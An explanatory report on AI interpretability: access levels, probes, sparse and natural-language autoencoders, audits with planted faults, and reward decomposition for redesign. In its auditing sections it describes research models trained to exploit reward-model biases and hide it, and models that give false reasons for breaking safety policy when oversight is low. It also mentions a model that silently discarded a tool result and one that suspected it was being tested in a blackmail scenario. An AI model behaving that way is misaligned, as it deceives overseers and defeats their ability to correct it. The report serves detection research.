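# How looking inside AI systems leads to changes in their design

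## What does it mean to have access to the inside of an AI system?

Most current AI systems, including chatbots, run on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training on data determines the settings of that arithmetic, and no programmer writes them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training, but nobody designs the mechanism that results.

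When a chatbot misbehaves, its developers can't look up a faulty line of code. They can change the training and hope that fixes the problem, or they can first try to find out what happened inside the system. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what happens inside. In this report, a redesign is any lasting change to a system's data, training objective, weights, architecture, interface or conditions of release that comes after a finding. Whether looking inside leads to better redesigns than watching behaviour alone is an empirical question.

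### The internals

A system's internals are everything in it other than its inputs and outputs. When a chatbot completes the words "The capital of France is", it first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. After the last layer, the program scores every possible next token, and "Paris" scores highest.

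The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply by. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt until someone trains the model again. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, and a researcher would look in them for traces of "France" or "capital city". A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the model's error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training consists largely of computing gradients and then shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

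Training data account for much of what is in the running program, though they are not part of it. They include the huge body of text from which a language model first learns and the material for post-training, the later stages that shape how the model behaves. Some of that material is preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

Many chatbots also produce pages of intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This is the easiest of the internals to read because it is already in words, but its reliability is doubtful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, cites several experiments in which the written steps did not fully match the process that produced the answer.

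### Who can see what

With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read, and usually alter, its weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two other kinds. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the system, such as its next-token probabilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

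Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box, though typically not the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts raw reasoning text as black-box access and further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues require something close to white-box access for such training. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that an auditor had "white-box access" unless it lists what that access included.

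| | Weights | Activations and gradients | Training data | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Yes, under internal controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contracted auditor | Usually no | Usually no | Little or nothing | Sometimes |
| Researcher with open weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer publishes them | Yes |
| Paying user | No | No | No | A summary, or nothing |

Developers guard their models' weights mainly for commercial reasons, but also because of concerns about national security and misuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which someone who stole the weights would not have to spend. Some developers still publish their weights as a business strategy, and much academic interpretability research depends on these models.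 Researchers who download one can compute any of its activations or gradients.

An auditor under contract often gets less access than that researcher. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often have only black-box access, sometimes with the reasoning text added. They have days to do their work, while the European Union's code of practice suggests at least twenty business days for most models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access to non-public information depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with giving more direct access to non-public information than in earlier engagements.

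People can examine the inside of a model without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. They describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the model through an interface, including on its activations and gradients, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Paying users have the least access. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that no setting on the company's models returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but most of the newer models return no reasoning text by default. Either way, customers pay for the full reasoning and receive it in encrypted form to send back with the next message. Anthropic says it withholds the raw reasoning to prevent misuse. Users could previously see more.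 *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud service AWS, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary.

### The tools

Being able to read a model's activations is of little use by itself, because raw activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Researchers need tools to turn them into something a person can evaluate.

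The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a text is about medicine, and suppose, to keep the sums easy, that an activation has only two numbers. She collects texts that are about medicine and texts that are not, runs them through the model and records the activation each time. The medical texts average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1). Subtracting gives the direction of the concept:

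(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The direction lies entirely along the first axis, so the second number carries no information about medicine. The point halfway between the two averages is (2, 1), so the threshold is 2 on the first axis. A new text with activation (2.6, 5) counts as medical, and one with (1.4, 1) does not. In a real model the lists are far longer, and researchers often fit the boundary with a statistical method instead of plain averages, but the idea is the same.

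The probe has found a correlation. If the medical texts in her sample also happened to be longer, the direction (2, 0) might stand for length. Even if it does stand for medicine, the model may never use it to produce an answer. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which experiments on the network then have to confirm. A probe also requires that somebody has already thought of the concept and assembled clean examples of it.

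One such experiment turns the same direction into a steering vector, which is added to activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. Adding (−2, 0) to the activation (3, 1) gives (1, 1), the average for non-medical text. If the model then stops answering as though the question were medical, the direction has some causal effect on its answers. If nothing changes, the probe was probably detecting a by-product. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, researchers instead strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge inside a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the vector is no longer added.

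With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to name the concept beforehand. An SAE is a second, smaller network that splits each activation into many parts, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. It is designed this way because networks seem to store more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, by letting the concepts overlap. An activation of two numbers has only two independent directions, but an SAE could keep a dictionary of fifty features and explain any one activation with two or three of them. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

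Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. A large set of features still leaves out much of the information that a model uses in its activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

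Attribution methods estimate how much each piece of the input, or each component of the network, contributed to a particular output. Some use gradients, which take little compute but describe the effect of tiny changes and can be very inaccurate for large ones. Others intervene on the network directly. For example, a researcher can save an activation from the run on "The capital of Italy is", paste it into the run on "The capital of France is", and see whether "Paris" changes to "Rome". If it does, that activation carries the difference between the two countries. The swap doesn't show where the network stores what both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

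The newest of these instruments, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), gives its reading in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two language models. One, the verbalizer, takes in an activation and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, takes in only the description and computes an activation from it. Training pushes the pair towards a small distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, and the score is the share of variance explained:

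1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A pair would score 0 if it always produced the mean and 1 if it rebuilt every activation exactly. Anthropic's scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well on that measure without being true. The researchers keep descriptions readable by first training both models on ordinary text summaries and by applying a penalty during later training, but false details remain. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore read the output for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model writes next. In one description of a half-finished couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through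 the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

### From a finding to a repair

Amodei hopes people will examine AI systems the way a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see how the treatment is going. For an AI system, this involves five steps: observing a behaviour or an odd internal reading, forming a hypothesis about it, finding the cause, changing the system, and measuring again. The research cycle that Sharkey and colleagues describe (take the network apart, describe what the parts do, validate the description) covers the first three. They add that researchers have too often mistaken a hypothesis for a conclusion, which amounts to skipping the third step.

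Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker, based on faint and misleading cues. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They then looked in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

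Those pairs are a likely cause. The surest way to check is to repair them, retrain the model and count its foreign-language replies, so the fifth step also tests the third. Because a retrained model differs from its predecessor in many ways, a fall in the count proves little unless a model retrained without the repair still has the fault.

### Open-loop and closed-loop training

Ordinary development goes almost straight from the first step to the fourth. A team trains a model, tests its outputs, adjusts the data or the objective in the hope of improving them, and trains again. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire calls this guess-and-check and explains its flaw with a distinction from control theory. An open-loop controller follows a fixed plan, like a toaster on a timer, which heats for two minutes whatever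 the bread looks like. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the result as it goes and corrects itself. McGrath writes that training is usually more like the toaster. The team chooses the data and the objective, starts the run, and learns afterwards what the model picked up.

The comparison is a little unfair if taken literally, because every training step measures an error and corrects the weights, and testing between runs also provides feedback, though slowly. But ordinary training gives no feedback on what the model is learning, only on how well it scores. Two models can score alike even though one has learned the task and the other has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

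McGrath illustrates the missing measurement with a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches the model both habits. To see what a text would teach before training on it, his team computes the gradient it produces, takes the dot product of that gradient with each SAE feature's vector, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the tokens. This gives a labelled list of what the update would affect. The list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also phrases beginning with "So" and an encouraging tone, which nobody had set out to teach.

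A developer would then choose from that list what the model should learn and act on the choice within the same run. McGrath concedes that this is a toy case and that a team could remove the pirate talk in other ways, such as with paired examples of both styles. Goodfire's business is interpretability, and McGrath's essay proposes a programme more than it reports results. He says the current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

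### What a developer can change

Whichever way the loop runs, the developer's options are the same:

- The training data. Staff can remove, repair or add examples, including failures that testers have provoked on purpose.
- The environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.
- The objective, meaning what the training process counts as an error or rewards.
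- The weights of a finished model, by a short round of further training or by direct editing.
- The architecture. Sharkey and colleagues review networks built so that few parts are active at once, or so that every decision passes through named concepts. Many attempts to make activations readable in this way have cost performance.
- The software around the model: its standing instructions, its tools, the filters on what goes in and out, or a steering vector that stays on permanently.
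- The interface, including how much of the reasoning users see.
- The release itself: when, to whom, with which safeguards, or not at all.

Only the developer's staff can change every item. A researcher with open weights can retrain a private copy, but this doesn't change the original for the people who use it. An outside auditor normally can't change any of the items and has to persuade someone who can. Auditors' findings most plausibly affect the decision to release, since companies already cite outside evaluations when they argue that a model is safe to deploy. This depends on auditors getting access before release because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators without it cannot find a dangerous capability until the public already has it.

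## Can people find the real fault by looking inside?

A developer who misdiagnoses a fault will repair the wrong thing, so the first thing to test is whether people who look inside a system find the right cause. Some of the evidence comes from faults discovered in existing systems, where nobody knows how many others were missed. More of it comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault and then see whether anyone can find it.

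### The horse classifier

The best-known discovery concerns an old-fashioned kind of image classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two programs that sorted photographs into categories such as "horse", "car" and "train". One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical technique. Both scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to the body language of the people around him.)

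The researchers used an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the program's score for "horse" and works backwards, dividing that score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for image x, and each R is one pixel's share of that score. Colouring the pixels by their shares gives a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap covered the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector program's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small line of text naming their source. Hardly any other photographs had such text. Nobody had noticed this because people don't look through ten thousand pictures one at a time, and because the test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the text raised the test score too.

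A heatmap is only a hint, so the researchers edited the pictures and confirmed that the Fisher vector program relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the program's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had its own fault, which the researchers at first missed. They had checked its heatmaps for all twenty categories by hand and seen nothing odd. Then they ran a program that groups similar heatmaps, and it separated out a cluster of aeroplane pictures. The network was relying on the padding in these pictures, which is filler added at the edges to make a picture square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it changed the network's output a good deal. So experts who had a suitable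 tool and were looking for this sort of problem could still overlook one.

### Faults planted on purpose

To measure how often people find the real fault, someone has to know the fault in advance. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, built six such problems into a dataset and a model, and watched eleven other data scientists look for them. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one of the faults, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

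Each participant used one of two popular tools. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input that people can inspect. Five used SHAP, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Four of the eleven caught the problem with age. One participant saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". Only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a find. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

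Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. In the two studies, most people who had a correct chart still didn't find the fault. Everyone had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

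The failure could lie in the tools or in the people reading them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested both. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network still separated sky from bamboo 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. Heatmaps from all fifteen attribution methods tested put weight on the background. The heatmaps' similarity to a reference map of the background ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

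The same methods did badly on other faults. When the researchers flipped the labels of a tenth of the training pictures, the heatmap for a mislabelled picture looked much like the heatmap for the same picture in a correctly trained model (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). When they scrambled the weights in the upper layers of a network, several methods, including some variants of the one behind the horse heatmaps, still produced nearly the same heatmap. Those heatmaps therefore can't reveal much about the upper layers.

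Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With heatmaps from three different methods, the median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
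| Learned the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. When shown the model that had learned the background, most said the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. This is awkward for the idea of looking inside, because a model with a spurious correlation gives right answers for as long as the correlation holds, and during that time the heatmap is the only warning. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heatmaps in a field where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

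### Asking the model instead

With a language model, it is easier to ask it why it did something. If the reply is honest, a tool that reads activations may add nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests of white-box tools never ruled this out, so the tools may have received credit for what questioning alone would have found.

Researchers trained 720 versions of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, each to follow a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a situation and answers yes or no when asked whether to break a safety policy. Its rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, whatever the other seven facts are. Each rule depended on one to four facts. Some models learned to add a true reason after the answer, some to add a false reason that named only irrelevant facts, and some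 to answer without a reason.

The auditor in this experiment was a pair of language models. It received ten inputs with the audited model's answers, wrote a guess at the rule and used that guess to predict the answers to ninety more inputs. In some runs it also received the audited model's stated reasons, and in others the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

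| What the auditor had besides ten answers | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave true reasons, reading them worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave no reasons or false ones, methods that use gradients helped by three to five points, and the other methods made almost no difference.

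An auditor doesn't know beforehand whether a model's stated reason is true. On these averages, trusting the reason instead of using relevance patching gains 2.4 points if it is true and loses 5.6 if it is false. Trust is therefore the better choice only if she thinks the reason is at least 70% likely to be true. That figure is rough, given the margins of error, and comes from one experiment, but it gives an idea of how useful a modest white-box tool is when a model's answer may be dishonest.

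Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the answers the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the auditor could already work out. If that is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits), the gain can't exceed √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already gives the rule away, it is zero, and no instrument will help.

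To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers checked how well each tool's scores separated the facts in the rule from the other facts, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Both gradient methods scored above 0.79, while SAE features scored about 0.50. The scores from the lens that translates activations into likely words mostly depended on which fact was being scored. A model that reads "colour: red" represents the colour whether or not it affects the decision, so a tool that shows what the model represents will, like a probe, show the colour either way.

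Prediction accuracy probably understates the usefulness of relevance patching. The auditors who had it were better at naming the right facts, scoring 78.4 against 61.6 for those without it on a measure that penalises both omissions and false additions. They struggled to recover the exact thresholds, and with four-fact rules every auditor's predictions were only 57 to 61% correct. But somebody planning a repair may mostly need to know which inputs drive a bad decision.

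Two-billion-parameter models with neatly labelled inputs are easy subjects. Zhong and colleagues find the failures more worrying for that reason, since a tool that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a commercial chatbot. This reasoning doesn't quite hold for the SAEs, which were ready-made for the original Gemma model and may have had no feature suited to a rule that the researchers added later. The researchers also let an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. After 78 attempts, the auditor had gained one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error.

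### Looking for a hidden motive

Auditors worry most about a model that hides an aim its developers didn't intend, which is very different from a rule about ten labelled facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on such a model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned in an earlier experiment. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during post-training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. As a result, it put chocolate into recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor, among dozens of other habits.

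Listing the habits wasn't enough. An auditing agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and use various tools, succeeded only if it found their common cause, which was that the model had learned what reward models overrate and was catering to it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found this cause 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

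That is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got a reply that included chocolate, ran the NLA over it and found descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but they helped agents see what the habits had in common.

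Some of the conditions favoured the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often included individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also extended an earlier study's grading rules to count evidence from the model's internals. This was sensible because the old rules gave too little credit to agents that had found the cause that way, but it means the people developing the tool also adjusted the test.

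Searching the training data was a strong alternative to looking inside the model. Agents that could search the first-stage documents often tried "reward model" or a similar term and found the fictitious study almost immediately. NLAs gave them no advantage and, if anything, distracted them. Agents with access to all of the training data did worse than agents with only the first-stage documents. They seem to have assumed that misbehaviour starts in post-training, so they searched there, and NLAs did help these agents.

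Data search works when some document states the fault in words that an auditor might think of. In this experiment, the researchers had written such a document. Anthropic points out that in a real model the relevant data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. NLAs would then be most valuable to somebody who has the model but not its data. Contracted auditors usually have neither the data nor the activations, and they can't use an NLA without the activations.

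### Descriptions that are false

An NLA can also mislead an agent or person who relies on it, because its verbalizer is a language model and can produce plausible text that goes beyond what the activation contains.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, break the descriptions into separate claims and compare each one with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and the share stayed roughly level as training went on, so training for better reconstruction evidently doesn't reduce it. The comparison gave some support to the researchers' rules for reading the output. Claims about the general theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a passage, and claims that appeared at several positions were more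 likely to be true than claims that appeared once.

A third check used the reconstructor. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

The claims discussed so far are about the input text, so anyone can check them. The claims that matter for a diagnosis are about what the model is computing, and there is no original to compare them with, so the researchers look for confirmation by a second method. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked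 out the answer before it used the tool, and they also contained references to deception.

The references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, not in the tokens before it, so the researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from before the model used the tool contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's reply. This supports the account of the early calculation but doesn't settle what the references to deception meant. The researchers' reading of those references is reasonable, but it remains a judgement. For the language-switching fault in the same model, they used a search of the training data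 as their second method, which gives firmer evidence.

NLAs can miss things as well as invent them. In one safety test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it suspected it was being tested. But the NLA descriptions showed no sign of suspicion, even at the tokens right next to those remarks. So an auditor can't rule out a problem just because the descriptions don't show one.

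### The weak record of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done poorly in nearly all of these comparisons. Google DeepMind reported weak results for them on practical tasks in 2025, and most later tests agree. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, SAEs added nothing to the ten answers. In the search for the hidden motive, they didn't reliably help in any configuration. The agents found features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea behind the habits. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) left SAEs out of its main results because they gave so little valid signal.

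In one partial exception, from an earlier round of the hidden-motive test, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE that wasn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an SAE works mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. If so, an auditor who has the data might as well search it directly.

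SAE features were still useful in the case of the rigged tool, where the researchers already had a hypothesis to check. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest. A dictionary of features can confirm a suspicion if it contains the right feature, but it is a poor place to start when nobody knows which feature to look for.

### How the test model was made

In every test since the horse classifier, someone planted the fault deliberately. Researchers call language models with deliberate faults "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. If planting a fault leaves traces that an accidental fault wouldn't, the tools will look better in tests than they are in practice.

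Szablewski and colleagues studied this using 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They gave each model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk in seven ways. Six add the quirk to a finished model, as is usual. The seventh puts it into the preference data used in the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. Because a fault that appears more often is easier to find, they adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often, with a few exceptions.

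The tools' success still varied widely with the training procedure. The version with the quirk in its original post-training was almost always the hardest or second hardest to diagnose with two of the tools, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Otherwise, the results showed little pattern. A procedure that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard, and the ranking sometimes changed with the base model. Diluting the training data with unrelated text, which people had expected to hide a quirk, made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and no different in four. Random variation probably doesn't explain these results, because reshuffling the training data changed the scores very little, though the researchers had the resources to check this for only one quirk.

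They also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a clean model of a different family learns from the outputs of a model that has the quirk. With activation oracles, investigators identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones, although both kinds showed the quirk about equally often. This may be because texts written to instil a quirk have an unnatural style, and training on them leaves a trace that the tools detect. A distilled model learns from ordinary-looking answers, so it wouldn't have that trace.

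The hidden-motive test used one target made by one procedure, and all 720 models that Zhong and colleagues trained were copies of one small model with rules added afterwards. Neither set of results is a reliable estimate of how often these tools would find a fault in a commercial system. If the pattern from the billion-parameter models holds for larger ones, which nobody has yet shown, the true rate is lower than in these tests.

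Szablewski and colleagues also got their strongest results when they had a copy of the model from before the quirk was added, so that they could subtract one model's activations from the other's. The tools generally did worse without such a copy. One always exists when a fault is added deliberately, but there may be none when a fault develops gradually during ordinary training.

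## How is a finding turned into a change in the system?

After diagnosing a fault, a developer still has to decide where to intervene. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and the developer has traced this to raters who preferred flattering answers. She could remove the flattering examples, change how training scores them, alter the model's activations during training, or edit the finished weights. Most of these methods act on post-training, so it helps to know how post-training changes the probabilities of a model's answers.

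### What a reward does

In a common form of post-training, the model writes answers, a reward function gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no other constraint, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so developers also penalise it for moving away from its starting behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, begin with a known result about where these two pressures balance:

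π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer before training, and π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. The reward is r(x, y), and exp(…) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power in the brackets. β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger β means a smaller change. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results of the multiplication must be rescaled to make the probabilities add up to 1.

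Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, one plain and one flattering, and β is 1. The model initially gives each answer half the time. The reward is 1 for the plain answer and 2 for the flattering one.

| Answer | Before training | Reward | Before × exp(reward) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 1 | 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 | 27% |
| Flattering | 50% | 2 | 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69 | 73% |

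With a β of 2, the flattering answer would reach only 62%, and with a β of 0.5, 88%. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal, so the formula shows the direction of training but not its exact endpoint.

Both answers are correct, so the second point of reward must be for the flattery. Training never sees that breakdown, because it receives only the totals, 1 and 2. Bhalla and colleagues make the hidden parts explicit by writing the reward as a sum with one term per concept:

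r(x, y) = log c₁(x, y) + log c₂(x, y) + …

Each c is a score for how strongly the answer shows one concept, such as correctness or flattery. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, each concept multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor. In the example, correctness multiplies both answers' probabilities by 2.72, so rescaling cancels it out. Flattery multiplies only the second answer's probability by another 2.72, which accounts for the whole shift from 50% to 73%. If the developer subtracts the flattery score of 1 from the second answer's reward, both answers earn 1 and stay at 50%.

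### Finding the concepts in the data

Nobody labels preference data with the concepts that made one answer win. Bhalla and colleagues look for candidates by running a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over both answers in every pair and recording which features fire in each. They applied this to Dolci, an open preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs from the Allen Institute for AI, in four steps:

1. They grouped features that tend to fire together, because a single SAE feature is often too narrow to match a behaviour that anyone cares about. This gave 814 groups.
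2. They sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to the features that fired in either answer, ignoring which answer had won. Sorting by the winners would have made the next step circular.
3. Within each topic, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset. Without the subtraction, a general habit of preferring longer answers would have made nearly every feature look popular, since longer texts set off more features.
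4. They kept the results that pointed the same way in both halves of the data and ranked them by size.

Each result is a hypothesis about what a model would learn from the data, for example to comply rather than refuse on a certain topic. Another version of the analysis, which starts from the prompts, can separate data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing harmless requests for advice. A simple count of refusals would mix the two.

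In the experiments described earlier, SAEs did poorly at finding hidden faults, but this task is easier for them because the features only have to indicate that a concept is present in a text. The researchers can also test the hypotheses by training a model on the data and seeing whether the predicted behaviours appear.

### Four ways to keep a concept out of training

Once the developer knows that her data reward flattery, she can filter the data, change the prompts, steer the activations or correct the reward. Bhalla and colleagues describe all of these as "explaining away" the concept. In each case, she makes something other than the weights account for the flattery, so training no longer pushes the weights toward it.

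Filtering needs the fewest changes to ordinary training. A classifier scores each unit of the training data, whether a whole example, a passage or a single token, and the developer removes or gives less weight to the units where the unwanted concept explains the preference. Removing a whole example also removes anything else the model would have learned from it. If the concept appears in only a few words, the developer can remove just those words, which worked well in experiments by Bhalla and colleagues for formatting habits such as bold type and emojis.

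Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in training data, including cheerfulness, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins, and then tried to keep a model from learning them. Token filtering was less reliable than the other methods for the broad traits. The goblin habit consists of using a particular word, so removing the word removes the habit. Cheerfulness can involve exclamation marks, encouraging phrases and upbeat examples, each of which may look ordinary on its own. A filter strict enough to catch them all would also delete a lot of ordinary text. Filtering of any kind can also only keep a model from learning a trait, not teach it the opposite one.

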